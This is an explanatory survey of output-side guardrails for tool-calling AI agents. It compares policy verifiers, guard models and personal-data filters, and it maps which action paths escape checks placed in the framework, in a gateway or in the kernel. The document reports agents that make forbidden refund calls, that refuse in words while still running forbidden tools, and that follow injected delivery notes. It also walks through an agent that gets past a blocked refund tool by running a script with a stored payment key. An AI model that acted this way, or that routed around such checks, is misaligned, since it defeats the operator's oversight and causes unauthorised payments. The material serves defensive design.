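# Output-side guardrails for tool-calling AI agents: verifiers, content-safety models and personal-data filters compared

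## What does it mean to check an agent's output?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a conversation, calls software tools, reads what they return, and continues until it has an answer for the user. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, pay refunds and edit code. An agent's output therefore includes tool calls as well as text. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, and it can move money or delete a record.

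Output-side guardrails are programs that check what an agent emits, or what its tools send back to it, before either takes effect. Input guardrails screen the user's message before the agent starts work. An output-side guardrail may be a language model that judges a tool call against a written policy, a classifier for harmful content, or a filter that searches for personal data, and each kind makes different mistakes.

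### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop runs a support agent with three tools. `get_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund` sends money to a card, and `send_email` writes to a customer. The developer has put the shop's policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads at the start of every conversation. A refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account, and the customer must first confirm the amount. A customer writes that a pair of $80 boots arrived damaged. The card used for the order is closed, and the customer wants the refund on a new one.

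Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a system of three parts. The language model takes in text and puts out text. The tool runner executes functions and holds the state of the outside systems. The runtime is ordinary code that passes material between the two. In the shop, their five steps look like this:

1. *Infer.* The model reads the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's message, and produces text. Here the text is a request to run `get_order` with the order's number.
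2. *Invoke.* The runtime parses that text, finds the tool call, and adds a record of it to what the model will read next.
3. *Execute.* The tool runner runs the function. If a call changes anything outside the agent, the change happens at this step.
4. *Feedback.* The runtime adds the tool result, in this case the order record with the original card on it, to the model's text. The loop goes back to the start, and the model may now ask for `issue_refund`.
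5. *Terminate.* When the model produces text with no tool call in it, that text goes to the customer as the reply.

The model writes a request, and other code either carries it out or rejects it, so the model never accesses the shop's database directly. An output-side guardrail checks the request before that code carries it out.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The application the user sees, called the host, contains a client that talks to servers offering tools. One server might connect to the shop's order system and another to its email. MCP's main developer kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's own release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A call is a short message with the tool's name and arguments, and the result comes back as content plus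 an error marker, according to the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). This format makes calls easier to check, because a program can read the card from the arguments of an `issue_refund` call without interpreting prose.

The specification also recommends that applications show tool inputs to the user before a call, validate results before the model reads them, and let a person deny any call. The protocol does not enforce these recommendations. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) observe in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the protocol defines how the parts communicate and leaves access control to whoever deploys it.

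### What a check can inspect

A guardrail can check a tool call's arguments before the tool runs, the tool's result before it reaches the model, and the agent's reply before it reaches the user.

A pending call can have the wrong arguments. The shop's agent might send the refund to the new card, refund $800 when the customer paid $80, or paste one customer's address into an email to another. According to AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, checks on the model's prompts and responses do not cover this step, because the model picks the tool and its parameters, and the tool runs with them unless a developer adds a check in between. Arguments can also carry an attack. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a tool server for the version-control program Git in which text supplied with a request could reach a function that executes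 commands on the machine.

With a tool result, the danger is what the model reads next. The result may bring back private data the task does not need. It may also contain an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions someone has hidden in a tool result or document to steer the agent. For example, a customer of the shop could write in an order's delivery notes that support has approved refunds to any card. `get_order` returns the notes with the rest of the record, and the model reads them in the same stream of text as the shop's policy. Errico and colleagues give the example of a support ticket that asks the agent to collect all the logs it can reach, zip them and upload them to an outside address "to help debug my issue".

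The damage an injection can do depends on what else the agent can reach. Errico and colleagues use developer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The shop's agent has all three with only two tools, because `get_order` returns private records and notes written by strangers, and `send_email` can write to anyone.

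Hou and colleagues searched 15,452 public MCP server repositories for dangerous flows into and out of tools. They confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, well under 1% of the repositories, but the count includes only flaws in server code that the researchers could find and verify. An order system without such flaws will still return whatever a customer typed in the notes.

An agent's reply can expose personal data, contain abusive or dangerous text, or misstate what the agent did, for instance by reporting a refund it never issued. The reply is also poor evidence of which tool calls the agent made. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests for forbidden data in fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also queried clinical data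 and exported a document with forbidden parameters. Even with safety instructions added to the system prompt, models refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway in 219 of several thousand runs.

They scored the wording of the final message after all the calls had finished, so some of these models may have fetched the records but left them out of the message. Leaving out the data limits the harm, but changing the final message can't undo a refund the agent has already paid.

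### Why a call differs from a reply

A tool call may do irreversible harm as soon as it runs, whereas a person can ignore a bad reply, a filter can withhold it, and the agent can correct it in the next message. This risk comes mainly from mutating calls, which change something outside the agent, for example by issuing a refund or making a booking. Such calls are common in customer service. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) found that 104 of the 114 retail tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, need at least one. Because read-only calls change nothing, some guardrails let them pass unchecked. This saves time but can expose personal data. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, an agent looked up an order before establishing who was asking, and then disclosed the details.

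The other difference is that a check can recognize a threatening reply from its text alone, but needs more information to recognize a harmful tool call. The call that would refund $80 to the customer's new card contains nothing offensive, and it would be proper if that card had paid for the boots. A check needs the policy and the order record to detect that the call is wrong. It also needs the conversation to determine whether the customer confirmed the amount.

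Uddin and colleagues describe an airline case in which the call contains even less information. A customer demands the cancellation of a flight, and the agent proposes `cancel_reservation` with a single argument, the reservation number. Whether the airline allows the cancellation depends on the cabin class, the time since booking, the insurance, and whether the airline itself cancelled a flight, none of which is in the call. The agent proposed the call even though it had already read the record that ruled the cancellation out.

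An agent can break policy with a tool it is permitted to use, for example by making a money transfer that exceeds the limit. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework for generating policy tests, uses a permitted tool in every violating case, so that a check cannot score well by memorising a list of banned tools. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of the airline requirements in τ²-bench concern procedure: obtaining consent, looking things up first, summarising, and doing things in order. It also gives a formal argument that a check needs the dialogue. If the same pending call is correct after one conversation and wrong after another, a check that is given only the call must give the same answer both times, so one answer will be wrong.

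A model trained to refuse harmful requests in chat can still make unsafe calls when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on the same requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, partly because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe.

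### Three designs

A *verifier* is a general language model prompted to judge whether a written policy allows a pending call or reply, given the conversation. With the shop's rules and the order record, a verifier has enough information to flag the new card.

A *guard model* is a model trained to label text or actions as safe or unsafe, under a list of harm categories or a policy that the user supplies. It checks for harmful content. Kang and colleagues place Llama Guard, an early and influential example with a fixed list of categories, in this group. They argue that company policy is a different problem, in which the customer and the agent are honest but a step in the procedure fails. A guard model with a standard list of harms has no category for an $80 refund, though it may well catch an abusive email.

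A *PII filter* looks for personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and card numbers, and masks, replaces or blocks what it finds. The refund call contains personal data whichever card it uses, so the filter cannot tell the right refund from the wrong one. It is far more useful for checking the email that goes out afterwards.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 refund calls proposed by its agent. Staff judge 50 of them forbidden, and the shop then runs a check on all 1,000.

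| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden call | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable call | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of bad calls that the check catches (40 of 50, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable calls that it flags (38 of 950, or 4%). *Precision* is the share of flagged calls that are bad (40 of 78, or about 51%). *F1* combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one figure, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. Here it is about 0.63.

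Almost half of the alarms in the table are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 4%, because acceptable calls outnumber forbidden ones by nineteen to one. If only 10 of the 1,000 calls were forbidden, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 8 justified alarms and about 40 false ones, and precision would drop to roughly 17%. Precision on a benchmark where half the cases are violations is therefore a poor guide to precision in a shop where violations are rare. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a check that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of the calls in the table.

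F1 also has a weakness, because it gives precision and recall equal weight and a shop may value one more than the other. A missed violation costs the shop $80, while a false alarm may delay an honest customer by a minute or drive the customer away.

Published figures show the same gap between test results and field results. Hou and colleagues built a scanner that analyses server code. It is not a guardrail, but its errors can be measured in the same way. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, a recall of 93.8%. On public repositories, it flagged candidates in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed a vulnerability in 87 of them, about one in five. As an example of a false-positive rate, the fixed rules that Gupta and colleagues used to score tool calls flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, depending on the model.

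A guard's recall and false-positive rate also depend on what a study counts as a flag. *AgentPolicyForge* grades a guard's responses by level and counts levels 2 to 4 towards both measures, although only level 4 stops the call. A guard could therefore have high recall in that study and still let many bad calls run.

### Why put the check outside the model?

A separate check can be useful even when the shop's refund rule is already in the system prompt, because the agent may not follow it. Kamath and colleagues tested a nearly identical case. Their system prompt stated that refunds go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund to go to a PayPal account, and had instructions to call any refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund.

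A system prompt is text that the model reads along with the rest of its input. It makes a forbidden call less likely, but it can't stop the tool from running if the model makes the call anyway. Code in the runtime can block the call, because the call has to pass through it. Uddin and colleagues give one reason models break rules they have been given. The policy arrives at the start, before the agent has retrieved the records that determine which rule applies, and by the time the agent acts, the relevant fact may be many messages back.

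Better prompts help. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Cartagena and Teixeira found that changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the rate of safe behaviour by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model they tested and by 57 in the most sensitive. A safeguard that depends this much on wording is hard to rely on, particularly when the developer may later edit the prompt for an unrelated reason.

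Newer models follow written policy better, though not perfectly. Kang and colleagues ran 24 airline tasks four times each, with the policy only in the system prompt. The right response to each task was to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23 of the tasks right every time, and GPT 5.4 got 18. Even the better record would leave many mistakes to catch at a shop that handles thousands of refunds, and smaller models need more help. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested compact agents on τ²-bench with and without a gate whose rules are written in the proof language Lean. It reports at least 33 forbidden calls executed without the gate and none with it.

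A gate has to stay in place because agents do not seem to learn from it. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls at the same rate whether or not enforcement was active. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, where it can check each attempt.

Code can guarantee that the check runs and that its verdict is enforced, but this does not make the verdict right. Kamath and colleagues raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, but the 100% covers only rules that someone had already written in a formal language. The gate in *LedgerAgent* uses 28 such rules, which developers specified in code, and does not check any policy clause that nobody encoded. A second language model acting as a verifier can read the whole policy as written,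 but it can also misread it.

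## Where can a check be attached, and which actions escape it?

A check can block only the actions that pass through it. Developers can put one inside the agent framework, in a gateway in front of the tool servers, or in the operating system's kernel, the core program that other programs must go through to open a file or a network connection. A check in the framework has the most information about what the agent is trying to do, while one in the kernel covers the most actions.

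### Hooks inside the framework

An agent framework is a library that supplies the loop, so a developer only has to write the prompt and the tools. LangChain, one of the best known, can run extra code (middleware) at fixed points in the loop (hooks), whatever the model decides. LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists six hooks. `before_agent` and `after_agent` run once per request, `before_model` and `after_model` run before and after every model call, and `wrap_model_call` and `wrap_tool_call` each enclose a single call.

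The useful hook for the shop's refunds is `wrap_tool_call`, which receives the `issue_refund` request, including the amount and the card, before any money moves. Its code can run the tool once, several times or not at all. Repeat runs are meant for retries, but a careless retry of a refund could pay the customer twice. An `after_agent` hook runs after the tools have finished, so it can change only the reply. In an example from LangChain's *Guardrails*, a small model labels the finished reply safe or unsafe, and the hook replaces an unsafe reply with a refusal.

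The order of middleware matters because the `after_model` hooks run in reverse. If the shop lists a policy check first and a PII filter second, the filter edits the model's output first and may mask a detail that the policy check needs. By default, LangChain's PII filter checks only the user's messages, and the developer has to switch on checks for replies and tool results.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the company's Agents SDK, separates checks on replies from checks on tools. An output guardrail runs only on the final reply, and only for the agent that writes it. A tool guardrail runs before and after each call to a function the developer has defined. It can let the call through, skip it and send the model a message instead, or halt the run.

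OpenAI's tool guardrails don't cover its hosted tools or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files. A newer version of the page adds handoffs, in which one agent passes the work to another, to these exceptions. If a shop guards `issue_refund` but also gives its agent the built-in shell, the agent's most powerful tool is unguarded. For shell commands, OpenAI suggests pausing for human approval.

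A check can also finish too late to stop an action. By default, the SDK runs input guardrails alongside the model to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time a guardrail flags the input.

### Checks that the agent can skip

Some products offer the check to the agent as a tool instead of running it from a hook. In 2026, the workflow automation company Zapier launched AI Guardrails, a set of detectors for personal data, toxic language and prompt attacks that can run as a workflow step or as an agent's tool. In a Zap, which is a fixed sequence of steps, the developer places the detector after the step that uses a model, and it runs every time. The detector only returns a result, so the developer has to add a filter that blocks on that result. In Zapier's Agents, the developer adds the detector to the agent's tools and writes in the prompt when to use it. Zapier says the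 agent will then use it "when its instructions call for it".

In destinationCRM's *Zapier Launches AI Guardrails*, Zapier executive Brandon Sammut calls the product "an actual enforcement layer". That description fits a Zap with a filter but not the agent version, where the check is no more reliable than any other instruction in a prompt. The agent may skip the check by mistake or because of an instruction injected into an order's delivery notes. If it does run the detector, it also decides what to do about the result. An optional check may still help an agent that follows its instructions catch a mistake in a draft email, but it can't stop an agent from issuing a refund.

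### Gateways and the kernel

A gateway is a proxy server between the agent and its tool servers. It can read each request's tool name, arguments and headers, and a company can use one gateway for agents built on different frameworks. The gateway does not receive the conversation unless someone forwards it, so it could compare the card in a refund call with the order record but could not check whether the customer had confirmed the amount.

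It also handles only the traffic that reaches it, and MCP lets an application start a tool server as a local program and talk to it without using the network. Checking calls also misses tool names and descriptions. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-DPT* that these enter the model's context before it makes any call, so a malicious server can steer the agent with a description alone. They mapped existing MCP defences to the part of the system each protects and found that most protect the tools, with persistent gaps in the host application, the transport between client and server, and the supply chain through which servers reach users.

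A check in the kernel covers actions that involve no tool call. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds one with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. One of its example rules kills any `git commit`, the command that saves code to a project's history, unless the tests have passed. The rule works even if the command sits inside a script the agent wrote earlier, where a check on tool calls would miss it. ActPlane also labels data and keeps the labels attached as programs read and write files, so a rule can stop anything read from a file of passwords from reaching the network.

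A kernel check has little information about what an action means. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects. A kernel check could decide 29% of them from a single event and another 16% from a sequence of events. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, which ActPlane does not do, and the remaining 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or writing style. A kernel check could probably decide even less of a shop's policy, because kernel events don't include the customer's consent or the card number. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

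### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure how much each placement covers. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an action, and eight placements for a check:

- no check at all
- a plain gateway for tool servers that the agent reaches over HTTP, the protocol of the web
- that gateway plus a block on all other outgoing network traffic
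- the same again, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway
- the framework's own permission checks
- those permission checks plus a gateway
- a policy engine inside the agent's process
- the kernel

An action is *checked* if it passes through the control, *bypassed* if it takes effect without passing through the control, and *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as the network block, stops it. The table gives the outcomes that Toyoda and colleagues derived from the designs. The "full gateway" has both the network block and the local servers. The three placements inside the framework or agent process share a column because their outcomes are identical.

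| Path | Plain gateway | Full gateway | Framework or process | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the agent's memory | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| File or socket operation by the agent's own process | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Program or script that the agent launches | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
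| Contact with a local go-between, such as a database | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Tool-server call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool-server call over standard input and output | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool-server call over another local channel | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool whose code calls another tool server | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
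| Work handed to a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Job left with a scheduler | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Background process that outlives its call | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Effect of model text without a tool call | bypassed | depends | bypassed | checked |
| MCP request other than a tool call | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
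| Request from a tool server back to the agent | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

A plain gateway is sure to check only tool-server calls made over HTTP. Five paths bypass every check placed above the kernel: operations by the agent's own process, local go-betweens, scheduled jobs, background processes, and requests from a tool server. Combining a gateway with framework hooks closes none of them. Yet gateways are the largest group among the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified, and kernel controls are rare.

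Some of the cells are debatable. The researchers say that a tool call does precede an operation by the agent's own process, so a hook could presumably judge the call, though not what the tool's code does afterwards. They also mark a tool's call to another tool server as bypassing hooks and a gateway used together, although the gateway alone may catch it. They drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and other paths may exist.

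To test the derived outcomes, the researchers replayed a fixed script of 15 actions on each placement, with no language model in the loop. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, and they compared this record with each control's own log. Before each run, the system submitted an action that the policy prohibited and continued only if the refusal appeared in the log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that missed everything.

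Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, launched programs, opened network connections or read credentials. The plain gateway, from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, recorded decisions only for the HTTP tool calls. Adding the network block also prevented two direct network actions. Permission checks combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions went ahead unchecked.

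ActPlane, which runs its checks in the kernel, checked seven of the eight actions that were not tool calls, allowing six and killing one. It missed the eighth, a network message, because of a known gap in its coverage. It also missed all seven tool calls because none of its installed hooks covered them, although a kernel control could in principle observe them. Together, the two sets of results suggest that framework checks plus ActPlane would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, far more than either did alone.

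These 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local calls over standard input and output, operations by the agent's own process, and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths come from analysis of the designs. The test measured only whether each action was checked, not whether the verdict was correct. Because the actions came from a script, the results do not show how often real agents leave the tool channel.

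### A refund that never calls the refund tool

Suppose the shop also gives its support agent a shell, so that it can sort exported spreadsheets. LangChain supplies ready-made middleware for this, which keeps a command session open for the agent. The refund to the new card could then go through as follows:

1. The agent calls `issue_refund` with the new card, and the check in `wrap_tool_call` refuses.
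2. The agent writes a short script that sends the refund order straight to the payment service, using an access key stored on the machine.
3. The agent asks the shell tool to run the script. The hook fires, but the request contains only a file name, with no card or amount.
4. The script connects to the payment service and pays the refund. This step involves no tool call, so no hook fires, and the traffic does not pass through the gateway.

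A verifier that reads every shell command might detect the script if the agent writes it through the shell, but it would be less likely to detect a script that was already on the machine. In OpenAI's SDK, a tool guardrail would not run even at the third step if the agent used the built-in shell.

A kernel check could detect when a program started by the agent tries to connect to the payment service, and stop it. It could not read the card or the amount, so the rule would have to ban the connection outright. If `issue_refund` ran on the same machine, the rule would also have to distinguish the approved tool from the script. The network block is simpler because it stops the script whatever the script's purpose. The shop could also keep the payment key off any machine where the agent has a shell, so the script could not authorize a payment.

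### Checking a reply while it streams

Most chat applications stream their replies, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. In these applications, an `after_agent` hook that replaces a bad reply runs too late, because the customer may already have read it. Tool calls don't have this problem, because a tool can't run until its arguments are complete, so a guardrail can check them first.

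*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off that arises when a guard model is designed to read whole replies. The application can hold the reply until the check finishes, which makes the customer wait, or show the text at once and risk showing some harmful material. Developers can ease this trade-off by holding back a small part of the text or by scoring the reply before it is complete.

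LangChain's PII filter holds back the last 128 characters of each block of streamed text and searches them together with the next piece when it arrives. If a card number arrives in two pieces, the filter can find it before the customer sees a digit. LangChain warns that the start of a match longer than 128 characters can still get through before the filter detects it. Card numbers and email addresses fit easily within that limit, but some kinds of access key do not. The filter treats streamed tool arguments and tool results the same way, since an application may display those too.

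No fixed buffer is long enough for some patterns, such as two forbidden phrases with any amount of text between them. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, solves this by saving the progress of the pattern search instead of the text, and deciding whether to release each piece before it is sent. The search has to allow for unfinished words. A rule against the word "cat" matches a reply that ends in "cat", but stops matching if the next piece adds an "s". Across 101,653 test cases with the text cut in different places, Frost's program made the same decisions as a full search of everything produced so far. But because the method withholds only the piece that completes the pattern, it suits banned combinations of phrases better than card numbers, whose first digits might already be on the screen.

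Harmful content has no fixed pattern, so a guard model has to classify a reply before it is finished. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version that labels each token, a word or piece of a word, as safe, unsafe or controversial. This version flags a reply only after two suspect tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms. It scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads whole replies. In nearly 86% of 813 harmful test replies, the first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm.

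Kavumba and colleagues trained a rival model, StreamGuard, to predict whether a partial reply is likely to turn harmful. On the same 813 replies, their largest model intervened on time in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%, while the strict 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard intervened on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. An intervention counts as on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, so a model that stopped every reply at its first word would get a perfect score.

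Stopping too early is a risk. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing method in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies. Qwen3Guard's streaming model tended to intervene before that token, which they attribute to the model reacting to keywords. Kavumba and colleagues tested for false alarms using harmless replies that share vocabulary with harmful ones. Their largest model and the strict Qwen3Guard each wrongly flagged about one in 22.

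A larger unit gives the guard more context. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reads a reply one sentence at a time. The threshold was chosen to prioritize stopping early over avoiding false alarms. The guard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text, so about an eighth would still have reached the reader. The shop could avoid this by holding each reply until the check finishes, a delay that is easier to accept for a two-line message about a refund than for a long answer.

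## How does an LLM verifier judge a pending tool call?

Kang and colleagues' verifier, PolicyGuard, examines a tool call after the agent proposes it and before the tool runs. It relies on a long prompt instead of the special training some developers give guard models to judge actions.

### A refund goes through PolicyGuard

The shop's agent proposes an `issue_refund` call for $80 to the customer's new card. PolicyGuard would handle it in five steps:

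1. *Intercept.* Code in the runtime looks at the tool's name. A read-only call such as `get_order` runs at once, but `issue_refund` is on the list of mutating tools, so the code holds it.
2. *Assemble.* The code builds a prompt from the pending call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the whole conversation, including tool results. It shortens any message over 1,500 characters.
3. *Mark.* The verifier goes through the checklist and marks each requirement "met" or "not met".
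4. *Decide.* The verifier passes or blocks the call. If it blocks, it also writes one to three sentences telling the agent what is wrong and what to do next.
5. *Enforce.* After a pass, the tool runs. After a block, the code sends the verifier's message to the agent as an error, and the tool never runs.

For the shop, the checklist might look like this:

| Requirement | What the verifier finds | Mark |
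|---|---|---|
| The agent has looked up the order | A `get_order` result | Met |
| The amount is no more than the customer paid | $80 in the order record | Met |
| The money goes to the original payment method or a gift card on the account | The old card in the record, the new card in the call | Not met |
| The customer has confirmed the amount | No such message | Not met |

The verifier blocks the call and returns a remediation, which is a message instructing the agent to offer the gift card on the account and ask the customer to confirm $80. If the customer agrees, the agent proposes a second call with the gift card as the destination, and the verifier passes it.

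Kang and colleagues instruct the verifier to trust facts only if a tool result confirms them, and to mark a step as not met if nobody performed it. The third mark therefore doesn't change if a customer writes that a supervisor has already approved the new card. For consent, however, the evidence is what the customer writes.

A language model generates the checklists in advance, once for each company policy. It separates the mutating tools from the read-only ones, lists the limits and required steps for each mutating tool, then checks the lists against the policy and corrects any errors. The checklist for an airline booking requires the agent to get the customer's ID, search for flights, offer insurance and get an answer, then list all the details before the customer confirms.

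The generated checklists contain mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists by hand with the 43 requirements they found in the policy. The checklists included 34 requirements exactly and 8 partly, and omitted the ban on changing cabin after the passenger has flown part of the trip. The free bag allowance for some passengers was three instead of four, and 5 of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy in some respect.

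Partly for this reason, the verifier also receives the original policy, and its prompt ranks the policy above the checklist. In one test, the researchers removed the policy and made any unmet checklist item force a block. The verifier then blocked 60% of mutating calls, up from 44%. On tasks that required a legitimate change, the agent's single-attempt success rate fell from 44% to 29%.

### Fifty airline tasks

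The main test used the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer. The agent should refuse in 24 tasks and, in the other 26, make a change, such as a booking, after following the proper steps. Each agent's verifier ran on the same model as the agent, so no agent was checked by a stronger model. The comparison system, ToolGuard, uses a language model to turn the policy into Python code in advance.

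The table counts the tasks that each agent solved in all four attempts.

| Agent | Guard | All tasks (50) | Refusals (24) | Legitimate changes (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| | ToolGuard | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| | PolicyGuard | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| | ToolGuard | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| | PolicyGuard | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 24 | 18 | 6 |
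| | ToolGuard | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| | PolicyGuard | 30 | 24 | 6 |

PolicyGuard raised the share of tasks solved every time by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 15 additional tasks, 13 were refusals. GPT 5.4 still completed only 5 of the 26 legitimate changes reliably, so the verifier stopped bad calls but did little to help the agent finish good ones. With the three agents pooled, the overall gain was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the gain on legitimate changes was not (p = 0.56).

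A score that counts only tasks solved in all four attempts rewards consistency. Gemini solved about 70% of the tasks in a single attempt with or without PolicyGuard, but with PolicyGuard it was more likely to solve the same task every time.

The checklist probably contributed much of the gain, since each agent gained just 2 points when the verifier had only the policy text. The gain also depended on the verifier model, falling from 12 points to 6 when the smaller GPT 5.4-mini replaced GPT 5.4. When GPT 5.4-mini was both agent and verifier, the share of tasks solved every time rose from 20% to 36%, perhaps because a weaker agent makes more mistakes that a verifier can catch.

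### Would a second look by the agent be enough?

Some of the verifier's benefit might come from making the agent reconsider. To test this, Kang and colleagues sent each pending call back to the agent itself, GPT 5.4, with the same policy and checklist. The self-check gained 4 points, compared with 12 for the separate verifier. The difference is only four tasks out of 50, on a single model, so its true size is uncertain.

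*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that checks some facts with code and puts yes-or-no questions about the conversation to a small judge model. In a control test, the researchers sent every mutating call back to the agent once, without judging it. The share of airline tasks that GPT-4.1 solved in all three runs rose only from 26% to 28%, compared with 40% under the full gate. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, the second look alone raised the share from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. A self-check is therefore worth trying before adding a separate verifier, though an agent that misread the policy the first time may well misread it again.

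### Rules compiled into code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system from IBM. A language model matches each part of the policy to the tools it governs and writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests. A model then turns these examples into tests, writes a Python check for each tool, and revises the code until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. When the agent is running, the Python code determines whether a tool call is allowed without calling a language model.

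The researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand. The best generated code passed 82% of them on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching. In a trial on 22 airline tasks where the customer's request broke the policy, ToolGuard raised the share solved in all ten attempts from 23% to 50%. Reminding the agent of the policy before every action raised that share only to 27%.

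In Kang and colleagues' comparison, ToolGuard helped GPT 5.4 but hurt the other two agents because it blocked so many calls. It blocked 71% to 79% of mutating calls, depending on the agent, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. An agent blocked by ToolGuard gets a fixed error message and often retries with different arguments instead of taking the step it missed.

Zwerdling and colleagues write that ToolGuard's checks have access to the conversation history, but Kang and colleagues say the checks receive none of it. The current package's documentation, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, supports Kang and colleagues. In its examples, a check receives the tool's name, its arguments and a way to call other tools. Without the conversation history, such a check, like a gateway, could catch the wrong card but not a missing confirmation.

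### What the call alone can't reveal

Kang and colleagues put a number on what a check loses when it sees only the call. Let A be the pending call and H everything that came before it, both dialogue and tool results. Let Y be 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it does not. The probability that the call complies, given the full history, is

p(H,A) = Pr(Y = 1 | H, A).

A guard that sees only the call gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between this score and Y. For a given history and call, the expected error is

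E[(Y − g(A))² | H, A] = p(1 − p) + (p − g(A))², where p is short for p(H,A).

The first term is uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second depends on the guard, which does best by setting g(A) to the average of p over all the histories that lead to the same call. The error left over is the variance of p around that average:

excess error = E[Var(p(H,A) | A)].

It is zero only if every history that ends in a given call makes that call equally likely to comply.

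Suppose an airline agent proposes the same booking call in 100 conversations. In 90 of them the customer has said yes, and in the other 10 the agent never asked. A guard that reads the conversation can tell these cases apart, so its error is zero. A guard given only the call minimizes its squared error by scoring every call 0.9, the share of customers who said yes. Its squared error is then 0.01 in 90 cases and 0.81 in 10, an average of 0.09. In practice this guard has to pass or block the call. Passing it every time gives 10 customers a booking they never approved, and blocking it every time stops 90 bookings that customers wanted.

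However, the formula applies fully only to a guard that receives nothing but the call. Of the 29 airline requirements that Kang and colleagues class as procedural, 10 depend only on a record that code could look up, such as the passenger's membership level, and the other 19 depend on what somebody said. Similarly, fixed code can check 16 of the 20 policies in *PROBE* (2026), which trains a model to find policy violations in a simulated flight-booking system. The other four, including explicit confirmation by the customer, need a language model's judgment.

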